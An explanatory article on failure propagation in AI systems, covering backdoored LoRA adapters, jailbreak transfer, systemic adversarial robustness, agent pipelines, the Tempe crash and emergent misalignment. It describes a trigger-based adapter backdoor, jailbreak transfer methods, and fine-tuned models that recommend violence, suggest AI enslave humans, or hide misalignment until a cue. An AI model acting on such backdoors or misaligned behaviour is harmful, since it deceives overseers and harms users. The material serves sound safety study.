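Many developers fine-tune a model by training a small add-on and leaving the base model's own weights untouched. The most common kind is a *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA. If W<sub>0</sub> is one of the base model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

W = W<sub>0</sub> + sBA

where B is a tall, narrow table, A is a short, wide one, and s sets the strength of the change. The width of B, called the rank, controls the adapter's size. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 hold 65,536 between them, or one for every 256 in the original.

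An adapter is a reusable module that a developer can add or remove without retraining anything else. It works on every copy of its base model, so it can also bring a flaw to each of them. The teacher that answered in French was a rank-8 adapter on Qwen3.5-9B, so anyone who installed it on a clean copy of that model would also install the backdoor. Comparing the model with and without the adapter would reveal the backdoor only if some test prompts contained a woman's name.

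Removing an adapter that has been kept separate restores the original model exactly, which is much easier than undoing ordinary fine-tuning. Once a developer adds BA to the base weights and distributes the result as a single model, a recipient who has only the combined weights cannot tell which part came from the adapter, though anyone who still has the adapter can subtract it.

Developers also merge models, for example by averaging the weights of two that they fine-tuned from the same base. If the base has weights W<sub>0</sub> and fine-tuning changed them by D<sub>1</sub> in one model and D<sub>2</sub> in the other, the average is W<sub>0</sub> + ½D<sub>1</sub> + ½D<sub>2</sub>. Merging therefore halves the weight changes that cause a flaw in D<sub>1</sub>. The flaw may or may not persist, because a model's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights, so the merged model needs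 its own tests. It may also have inherited flaws from either model or that model's ancestors.

### Why adversarial inputs work on more than one model

An adversarial input made for one model often works on another that the attacker has never used. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) traces this to how networks store information. A network can represent a concept as a direction in its internal space, and it usually has more concepts than dimensions. The directions therefore can't all be at right angles, so activating one concept partly activates others. If two directions are 60 degrees apart, a full unit of one concept registers as half a unit of the other.

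Ordinary inputs activate few concepts at once, so these side effects stay small. But an attacker can choose an unusual combination of concepts whose side effects add up to a wrong answer. The same combination will work on another network that arranges its concepts similarly. Training data influences this arrangement because networks tend to keep concepts that often occur together from interfering with each other.

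Stevinson and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between small networks that differ only in their random starting weights. When the parts of the input varied independently, each network developed its own arrangement of concepts, and 5% of attacks transferred. That rose to 33% when the parts were related in pairs, and to 98% when relationships ran through the entire input and the networks developed almost the same arrangement. When a network had enough dimensions to keep every concept separate, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Larger image classifiers also developed similar arrangements from different starting weights. Stevinson and colleagues say that crowding concepts into too few dimensions is enough to cause adversarial weaknesses, but is not their only cause.

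Some attacks work mainly on the model they were designed for. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks that change a model's input with attacks that change its internal state directly. It considered two networks that always give the same outputs but represent information differently inside. A change to the input must affect both equally, but a change to the internal state that harms the first network will usually do little to the second. If the second network's internal space is a random rotation of the first's, with 4,096 dimensions, the typical effect is about 1% as large. Experiments with image classifiers and language models fitted this prediction. The same reasoning suggests that a flawed adapter, which also acts inside the model, is mainly a danger to the base model it was made for.

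Gupta and colleagues also tested 16 systems that each combined an image component with a language model. They developed text attacks against two systems at a time and tried them on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher on systems with the same language model as the attacked pair. Sharing the image component made little or no difference. So a modular system may share some weaknesses with every other system that uses one of its modules, but some modules matter more than others.

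Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a way to predict when jailbreaks would transfer between 20 open language models. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded which prompts it represented as close to one another. They counted two models as similar if both grouped the prompts in similar ways. They then tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. When two models were very similar, strong jailbreaks for one reliably worked on the other. Less similar pairs gave mixed results, so a low similarity score did not rule out transfer.

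Angell and colleagues then made models more similar by distillation, using three teachers and three students from different model families. They trained the students only on the teachers' answers to harmless requests. Even so, jailbreaks that worked on a student became more likely to work on its teacher. They conclude that developers should add safeguards outside the model, such as a separate classifier that can be tested and updated independently. This supports a modular design, provided that the classifier is not derived from the model it checks.

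### Systemic Adversarial Robustness

Transfer tests usually involve two models at a time. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ask how many different attacks it takes to break a group of models. Their measure, *Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (SAR), applies to one task at a time, such as classifying a certain image or refusing a certain harmful request. SAR is the smallest number of attacks that together break a chosen fraction of the models, divided by the number of models in the group. A low value means the models share weaknesses. If no set of attacks can break the chosen fraction, SAR is defined as 1.

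Suppose an attacker has three attacks to use against six models.

| Attack | Models it breaks |
|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 |
| Y | 4, 5, 6 |
| Z | 1, 2, 4, 5 |

No single attack breaks all six models, but X and Y together do, so SAR for the whole group is 2/6, or 0.33. If the attacker needs to break only four of the six, Z alone is enough, and SAR is 1/6, or 0.17. If each attack had worked on just one model, breaking all six would have taken six attacks, and SAR would have been 1.

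SAR can fall even when each model, tested alone, looks as robust as before. For example, six models might face three attacks, one of which breaks models 1 and 2, another 3 and 4, and the last 5 and 6. Breaking all six models takes all three attacks, so SAR is 3/6, or 0.5. The models then train on the same teacher, after which the first attack breaks all six and the other two break none. Each model is still vulnerable to one attack, so the success rate against each model is unchanged. But one attack is now enough to break all six, so SAR falls to 1/6, or about 0.17.

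### Groups of image classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with three groups of 20 classifiers. The classifiers in the low-diversity group differed only in their random starting weights. Those in the medium-diversity group had the same architecture but were trained on different selections of the training data and with different methods. Those in the high-diversity group also differed in architecture. An attack could change each pixel by a small amount, and it succeeded if a classifier changed its answer.

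The high-diversity group had a clearly higher SAR than the others when only small changes were allowed, and it kept its lead as the permitted changes grew. Architecture may not be the only reason, because this group was also the most accurate, at 99.2% compared with 98.0% and 98.3%, and its members may have been harder to fool individually.

In the second test, the researchers gave the same classifiers a common teacher. They trained a new classifier, had it label 240,000 images of digits, and continued training the high-diversity group on those labels. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell substantially, while the success rate against individual classifiers hardly changed. This matches the imaginary example, and it happened even though the classifiers still had different architectures.

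### Groups of language models

The researchers then tested two groups of language models on harmful requests. One group had eight models from five developers, and the other had five Qwen models and one Llama model. The researchers trained both groups on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 and then on text from Claude Opus 4.6. At each stage, they estimated how many attacks it took to break the group, averaged over 100 requests.

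| Group and target | Before | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, break all | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models, break half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Six models, break all | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models, break half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

Most of the decline in the group of eight came after training on DeepSeek-R1's text, while most of the decline in the group of six came after training on text from Claude Opus. Neither teacher was consistently worse, so the effect must also depend on the students.

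After a third group, made up of ten small models, was trained on DeepSeek-R1's text, its SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. The models became considerably easier to break together but also somewhat easier to break individually, so the two effects were less clearly separated than in the digit classifiers.

These comparisons don't prove that a shared teacher caused the whole decline. Fine-tuning of any kind can weaken a model's safeguards, which is why Angell and colleagues mixed refusals into their training data. A model that answers a harmful request without any attack counts as broken, so weaker safeguards alone could reduce the number of attacks needed. The main tests compare each group with the same models before fine-tuning. A fairer control would be a group whose members trained for as long on text from different teachers.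 The comparison is especially hard to interpret for the six-model group, because its members started as base models without safety training.

### Limits of the estimate

Finding the minimum number of attacks is impractical for large models, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a *greedy* method. It looks for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats the search on the rest. In the table of attacks X, Y and Z, it would start with Z, which breaks four models. It would then need X for model 3 and Y for model 6, so it would use three attacks when two are enough and report a SAR of 0.5 instead of 0.33.

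A mathematical guarantee limits this kind of waste. Suppose every search finds an attack that breaks at least a fraction q of the number of models that the best possible attack would break. To break τ models, the greedy method then needs at most 1 + (ln τ)/q times the minimum number of attacks. For eight models, this limit is about 3.1 times the minimum if every search is perfect (q = 1) and about 5.2 times if each search does only half as well as possible (q = 0.5). Nobody can observe q for a large language model, and no practical search is certain to achieve any particular value, so the guarantee helps show where errors come from but does not provide a measured margin of error.

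The true minimum number of attacks cannot be higher than the number the researchers used, but it could be lower, because an attacker with a better search might break the eight models with fewer than 5.41 attacks on average. A low estimate is therefore more informative than a high one. This also makes the comparison before and after training harder to interpret, since some of the apparent decline could mean that effective attacks had become easier to find, even if the true minimum had changed less. The researchers saw the same downward trend with other attack methods, so the result is less likely to depend on one search method.

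## How a failure moves through a modular system

When one module produces a wrong result, the next module may pass the error on, make it worse, correct it or stop the process. The outcome depends on how capable the modules are, what information each one has access to, and what the system does when a check fails.

### Errors along a chain

Suppose a system has five stages, each of which does its own work correctly 98% of the time. If the stages make mistakes independently and any mistake makes the final result wrong, the system is right 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 90.4%, of the time. Its error rate is about 9.6%, nearly five times that of a single stage.

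If a checker at the end catches 80% of the wrong results and someone corrects each one, 1.9% of all results are still wrong. A checker that runs on the same base model as the stages may share their blind spots, and Gradient Institute adds that a model may rate its own style of reasoning too favourably. If the checker catches only 40%, 5.8% of results are still wrong, three times as many. Both catch rates are illustrative assumptions. Real checkers also introduce errors, and one that wrongly "corrects" 1% of the good results would add about 0.9 percentage points to either total.

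The example also assumes that no later stage repairs an earlier mistake. Suppose instead that each stage puts right 30% of the wrong results it receives. If a fraction w of results is wrong before a stage, the fraction afterwards is

0.7w + 0.02(1 − w)

When later stages can repair the errors they receive, 5.3% of results are wrong after five stages, even without a checker. That fraction never rises above 6.3%, however many stages the developer adds, whereas without repair it approaches 100%. The ability to repair errors therefore matters more in longer chains.

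The 90.4% figure also assumes that the stages fail independently, which is a strong assumption. If all five failed on exactly the same inputs, the system would be right 98% of the time, but a checker with the same weakness would catch none of the errors.

### What a later stage needs to repair an error

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, measured how well later stages repair a planted error. They divided mathematics word problems between four stages, which extracted the facts, set up the calculation, computed the answer and formatted it. They then put a wrong value in the first stage's output. In one version, each later stage saw only the previous stage's message, while in another it also saw the original problem. The table gives the percentage of 120 problems that each version answered correctly.

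| Model | One direct call | Four stages, no fault | Fault, previous message only | Fault, original problem visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83 | 57 | 21 | 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82 | 69 | 20 | 58 |
| Phi-4 | 78 | 83 | 19 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 20 | 13 | 37 |

Seeing the problem helped every model. The benefit shrank as the researchers replaced more of the problem's words with blanks, so it came from the content and not from the longer prompt. On Qwen3-14B, most of the gain came from showing the problem to the one stage that received the wrong value.

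The information given to the checker mattered just as much. Accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher when the inspector received the original problem than when it didn't, and with the two Qwen models, the inspector without the problem changed no answers. These are small models, and stages that receive only the previous message are an extreme case. Still, the result shows a drawback of narrow interfaces, which make a system easy to inspect but can also remove the information a later module needs to detect a mistake. The table's second column also shows that for three of the four models, the strict pipeline did worse than a single call even with no fault in it.

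Errors can shrink along a chain when every agent has the full context. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of agents on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. Each agent received the original prompt and everything earlier agents had written. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents seem to have lost some correct material while removing unsupported claims. Both results are compatible with Bu and colleagues' experiment, because here every agent could go back to the question.

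### How a boundary contains a failure

Suppose one module reads invoices and another pays them, and the first misreads £1,000 as £10,000. The boundary between the modules can limit the damage in several ways.

The paying module can validate its input by comparing the amount with the original order, which would reveal the mistake. Checking only that the amount is a number would not help, because £10,000 is a number. Useful validation therefore often needs a second source of information, as the inspectors in the experiment by Bu and colleagues did.

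Limiting a module's permissions can contain an error that the system hasn't detected. If the paying module needs a person's approval to send more than £2,000, a mistaken payment above that amount won't go out automatically. Limits therefore help against flaws that nobody foresaw, but they don't make the system's answers more accurate, and mistakes within the limit still get through.

The reading module can also pass on its uncertainty. If it reports that one digit is smudged, the paying module can request another reading. If it sends only its best guess, the paying module can't distinguish that guess from a clear reading. But reported confidence helps only if it is lower when the reading module is more likely to be wrong.

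Finally, the system needs a safe fallback for when a check fails. An invoice system might hold the payment until a person looks at it, since a day's delay usually does little harm. A moving car may have no harmless way to wait, so its designers have to decide beforehand what it should do while its modules' outputs conflict.

### Flaws that boundaries create

Dividing a system into parts also creates places where messages can get lost or arrive incomplete. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Messages Go Wrong*, using more than 29,000 runs of agent teams on 100 tasks. They deliberately disrupted messages between agents, for example by dropping, delaying or corrupting them. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in a failed task. This figure measures how damaging such faults can be, but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

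Among failures with complete detection records, 20.7% produced no immediate warning sign, and the share rose to 76.2% when a message arrived with some of its content missing. Such a message can still have a valid format, so a verifying agent may accept it without detecting that the evidence is incomplete. Software that exchanges rigidly structured data has standard ways to detect a missing field, but an agent that reads prose often lacks information about what the message should have contained.

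Teams with a flat structure completed 53.0% of their tasks despite the faults, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. Nearly all of this advantage came from the last hand-off, where evidence goes to the agent that verifies the result or makes the decision. When that message disappeared, a flat team could often get the evidence by another route, but not if the same fault affected both routes. On matched tasks, switching to a flat structure rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching to another language model rescued at most 4.5%.

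Strict formats can cause failures too. *MASLab* (2025), a study of agent-team software, examined an unusually bad case, the AgentVerse system running on the model Qwen-2.5-14B. In one step, the model must list the agents to recruit in an exact format. Format errors accounted for 53% of the system's failures on a general knowledge test and 57% on a mathematics test. In those cases the team never gave a final answer, whether or not the model could have solved the problem. The example shows that an otherwise harmless formatting error at the boundary between modules can make the whole system fail, though newer models probably follow formats more reliably.

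Other mismatches arise when one side of an interface changes. Vardhan (2026), in *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, lists examples from production systems, such as a data format change that breaks the next module without warning, or two services that define the same quantity differently. Vardhan argues that most failures of deployed AI begin outside the model, but gives no data on the proportion.

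### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, records in unusual detail how the car's modules interacted badly.

Uber had fitted its own driving software to a Volvo. The software detected and classified nearby objects, predicted where each one would go, and then planned the car's movements. It predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It also predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was.

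| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's way, so the car planned to steer around it |
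| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, so the software recognised an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's lane, so the software sounded a warning and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was crossing the road. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. This omission in the specification made losing those positions much more dangerous.

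The next problem was that a rule meant to limit the effects of false alarms made a correct alarm less useful. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When the software detected an emergency, it therefore held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. At both the start and the end of the delay, avoiding the crash required harder braking than Uber's limit allowed. The software would not brake hard merely to reduce the force of a collision, so 0.2 seconds before impact it only sounded a warning and planned to slow gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

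The Volvo also came with its own separately developed emergency braking system, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems could not run together because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so its results may be too favourable.

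That left the operator as the fallback. She had been looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The software's flaws were not the official main cause, but they left the outcome depending on one person's attention, because Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one in autumn 2017.

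During the trip, the software reported no sensor or system failure. Its parts mostly did what their designers had specified, so testing each part against its specification might not have revealed the danger. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, removed the one-second delay, and worked with Volvo so that both braking systems could run together. In Uber's simulation, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. A driving system trained as a single unit would have no fixed hand-off of this kind, though it could lose the same information in a way that is harder to trace.

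### Mistakes that agents pass to each other

Teams of language-model agents have looser interfaces than the car did, because the agents mostly exchange ordinary text. Cemri and colleagues sort these teams' failures into 14 types in three groups: poorly specified tasks or agent roles, misunderstandings between agents, and poor verification of the work.

*OrchestraBench* (2026) took five failure types from this taxonomy and planted them in a chain of arithmetic steps carried out by Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a calculation tool failed, the agent worked out the answer by hand and the error went no further. When the agent's context contained irrelevant or wrong material, when subagents returned conflicting results, or when the agent acted too early, the error reached every later stage and the final answer was never right. Retrying delayed detection and didn't fix the error, because its source was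 still there. The agent could repair the tool failure because it recognised it as a fault, but it treated the other three as ordinary information.

Failures that nobody planted follow a similar pattern. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 recorded failures of agent teams and found that errors usually entered early, mostly as wrong decisions or invented claims about the state of the task. In most of these runs, the record already contained evidence that could have stopped the failure, but no agent used it. A problem was detected in about a third of the runs, but this never led to the incorrect information being removed. The paper recommends checks that use the evidence the working agent ignored and compare its beliefs with the actual state of the task. It studied only failed runs, so it can't show how often teams notice an error and recover.

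### Does the structure of a team contain errors?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, on tasks including web research, financial analysis and software repair. Every arrangement had the same tools and total budget. In one kind of team, called independent, the agents never communicated, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them.

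| Structure | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent | Error amplification in the traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus messages between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates, based on the text that the agents produce, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Independent teams cannot have failed 17 times as often as a single agent, which failed on 53.4% of tasks. Even a team that failed every time would have had only 1.87 times as many failures. The third column, calculated from the average success rates, shows much smaller differences. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failures at about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

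*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes the two large figures alongside a theorem that a team of n agents fails at most n times as often as one agent, if the agents make mistakes independently and any mistake spoils the result. The five-stage chain's error rate was 4.8 times that of one stage, which is within this limit. The figure of 17.2 came from teams of no more than four agents, so it exceeds the limit, which is another sign that it measures something else.

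When Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification had no statistically significant effect of its own on performance. Teams whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, but the checking used up part of a fixed budget. Teams with a central coordinator completed about the same share of tasks as a single agent but needed 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for the single agent.

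These averages combine tasks with very different results. On financial analysis, a central coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study news, company filings and business operations separately. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, it lowered the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three turns. The team assigned finding the recipe, checking the inventory and making the object to separate agents, though only the last job needed its own agent. Modularity helped when the task divided into nearly separate parts, much as Simon's account of decomposable systems would suggest.

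A coordinator can also spread a mistake. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false statement in a team and tracked how many agents repeated or relied on it. By the end, it had reached all the agents in teams with a central hub, 98% in teams where agents communicated as equals, and 92% in teams arranged in layers. When agents in the same layer could also message each other, it reached 82%.

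Their model of this process resembles models of infectious disease. In each round, an agent that holds the false statement has a chance β of persuading an agent that reads its output, and an agent that already holds the statement has a chance δ of dropping it. If every agent reads k others, the error initially spreads when

βk > δ

For the teams of equals, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With k = 3, for example, βk is 1.11, which is higher than δ can be, since δ is a probability. The error would therefore spread at first even if every agent dropped it after each round, because other agents would persuade them again. To prevent this, the team would have to become less likely to accept the statement, for instance by checking it against an outside source.

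The two studies seem to disagree about central coordinators because they tested different situations. The coordinator in Kim and colleagues' experiments cross-checked the work before combining it, while the hub in Xie and colleagues' experiments mostly passed the false statement on. A central agent can stop many errors, but it can also spread any error it misses to the whole team. A coordinator that shares a base model with the workers is more likely to miss the errors they have in common.

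### Services that many systems call

A model provider or a gateway, which is a service that forwards each request to one of several models, is a module in thousands of otherwise separate products. When such a module fails, the failure appears in many products at once and spreads within each.

The best choice for one customer can make failures more widely shared. Suppose every provider is available 99.5% of the time and providers fail independently. A product whose five stages use five different providers, with no backups, works only when all five are available, which is 97.5% of the time. If all five stages use the same provider, the product works 99.5% of the time, but its interruptions coincide with those of every other customer that relies on that provider.

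Keeping a second provider as a backup is more effective. If the two providers' outages are independent, both are down only 0.0025% of the time. But if every request passes through one gateway that is down 0.1% of the time, the gateway causes about 40 times as much downtime as the two providers failing together. A second route helps only if the fault does not affect both, as Zhou and colleagues also found with messages. The backup model must also produce output that the next module can use, or switching to it will replace an outage with a format error.

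A service can also keep answering while some of its answers get worse. This happened at Anthropic in 2025, when 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour went to the wrong kind of server. A fallback that switches providers only when a request fails or takes too long might never have activated, because the servers were still responding.

Agents are especially exposed to this kind of partial failure because one task may need many calls. If a task made ten calls during that hour and the service routed each independently, the chance that at least one went to the wrong kind of server would be 1 − 0.84<sup>10</sup>, or about 83%. If the service tended to send related calls to the same server, fewer tasks would have been affected, but each of those would have had several misrouted calls. These figures describe exposure to misrouting, and not every misrouted request produced a worse answer.

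Customers can look for such problems by regularly sending the service questions with known answers and comparing the results over time. They need enough questions to detect a fault that affects only a small share of requests, and some should resemble the product's actual work. Retrying a failed request still makes sense when the failure is brief. During a larger outage, thousands of customers retrying immediately can add to the load on a recovering service, so well-designed software waits longer after each attempt and eventually switches to its fallback.

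## How a failure spreads inside an integrated system

Modular systems often fail because one part discards information that a later part needs, as happened in the Tempe crash. Developers can avoid fixed hand-offs between parts by training the whole system together. But the same weights then serve many tasks, so a change meant for one task can affect others, and engineers have fewer places to inspect or stop an error.

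### What joint training changes

The perception module of a conventional self-driving car usually describes each object with a box and a label, such as "pedestrian". Kapse (2026) explains in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that this leaves out the surrounding scene, which could help the planning module. The parts of a jointly trained system can instead exchange long lists of numbers whose meaning develops during training. For a pedestrian, the numbers might capture the position of the head, arms and legs. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a paper on driving benchmarks, this richer exchange preserves information about the scene and limits the build-up of errors.

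In joint training, if the planned path differs from the one in the training example, the training program calculates how each weight contributed to the difference and slightly adjusts all the weights, including those that process the camera images. The image-processing part therefore learns to keep the details that the planner uses.

The parts also adapt to each other's mistakes, so correcting one mistake can make the whole system worse. Suppose the early part always places objects slightly too far away. The planner can learn to leave extra room, and the car drives well. If an engineer later corrects only the distances, the planner will still leave extra room, and the car will stay too far from everything.

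Shared weights can also link tasks that seem unrelated. Let g<sub>A</sub> list how much the error on task A would rise for a small increase in each weight, and let g<sub>B</sub> do the same for task B. A small training step of size η on task A changes the weights by −ηg<sub>A</sub>, so the error on task B changes by approximately

−η(g<sub>A</sub> · g<sub>B</sub>)

The dot means multiplying the two entries for each weight and adding the results. In a model with only two weights, where g<sub>A</sub> = (3, 1), g<sub>B</sub> = (−2, 1) and η = 0.01, the step lowers the error on A by about 0.10 and raises the error on B by about 0.05. If A and B belonged to separate modules with no weights in common, every product would be zero, and training one would not change the other's weights.

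When the sum is positive, training on one task improves performance on the other, which is a large part of why general-purpose models work. But real training takes thousands of steps on billions of weights, so developers mostly learn about side effects by testing for them afterwards.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's answers contained security flaws that the user had not requested and the assistant did not mention. According to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some of these answers recommended violence, and one suggested that AI should enslave humans.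 Betley and colleagues called this side effect *emergent misalignment*.

They also trained two control models. One learned secure answers to the same coding requests. The other learned the same insecure answers, but the users in its training examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Since the second control learned the same code, the insecure code alone could not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the context mattered, because giving a teacher flawed examples does not imply bad intentions.

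Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later found that training on the teaching control data could also lead to misaligned answers. When they worded the test questions like the teaching requests, a GPT-4.1 model trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording.

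Other kinds of bad training data have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong answers in any one of these subjects caused broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. Subtle mistakes did slightly more damage than obvious ones, and they are harder to catch by reading the training data.

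Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. Because a grader's score contains much less information than a written example, they suspect that training activates something the model already contains.

### How widely the effect varies

The 20% figure applies to one model, one dataset and one set of questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded test items on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice, for instance, did not count as emergently misaligned for giving more of it.

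Their score measures how much of the remaining room for deterioration a model used up. If r is the rate of a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards, the score is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives a score of 0.5. Average scores across all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero. Ministral's results on tests of ability also fell by nearly seven percentage points, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence.

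In these experiments, models trained on the insecure-code dataset gave an average of zero misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight main questions, but they scored 0.18 for discrimination. A short list of questions can therefore miss a change that other tests detect. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so another run might give different scores.

The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may have a structural cause. The researchers trained small add-ons, and in this model the add-ons changed the attention components (which move information between tokens) in only 16 of 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. If they are right, a different kind of fine-tuning could still misalign the model.

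### Repairs that hide the problem

The model misaligned by insecure code seemed easy to repair at first. When Wang and colleagues trained it on just 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, even though insecure code had caused the misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues checked whether such repairs hold when a question resembles the harmful training data. In the first three rows of this table, the resemblance came from an instruction to write the answer as a piece of Python text. In the last row, it came from wording like that of the teaching requests.

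| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code mixed with harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing harmless data into the training hid the misalignment from ordinary tests but left much of it in place. This matters because a developer who accidentally trains on bad examples will nearly always mix them with good ones. Training on harmless data afterwards worked far better. The misalignment rate with the cue was then only 0.41%, though this was still about ten times the rate without it.

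The cue does not have to involve code. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

A third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, such as telling the model to play an evil assistant. When that instruction is left out after training, the model behaves much better. However, harmless instructions of a similar form, such as a request to be truthful, sometimes brought the misalignment back.

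*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason to distrust quick repairs. A few good examples seemed to realign its models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. So a model may learn to behave well only when the input or output has some superficial feature, and a tester would have to guess which one.

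### Why narrow training spreads

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to the erosion of a model's safety training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training.

Wang and colleagues instead propose that the model shifts towards a character it learned from its original training text. A character who gives bad advice fits the narrow training data, but also behaves badly in other ways. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many individual features. One feature, which they named the toxic persona, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

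Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that training on bad advice also weakens features connected with being a helpful assistant. Strengthening the most important of these features brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models tested.

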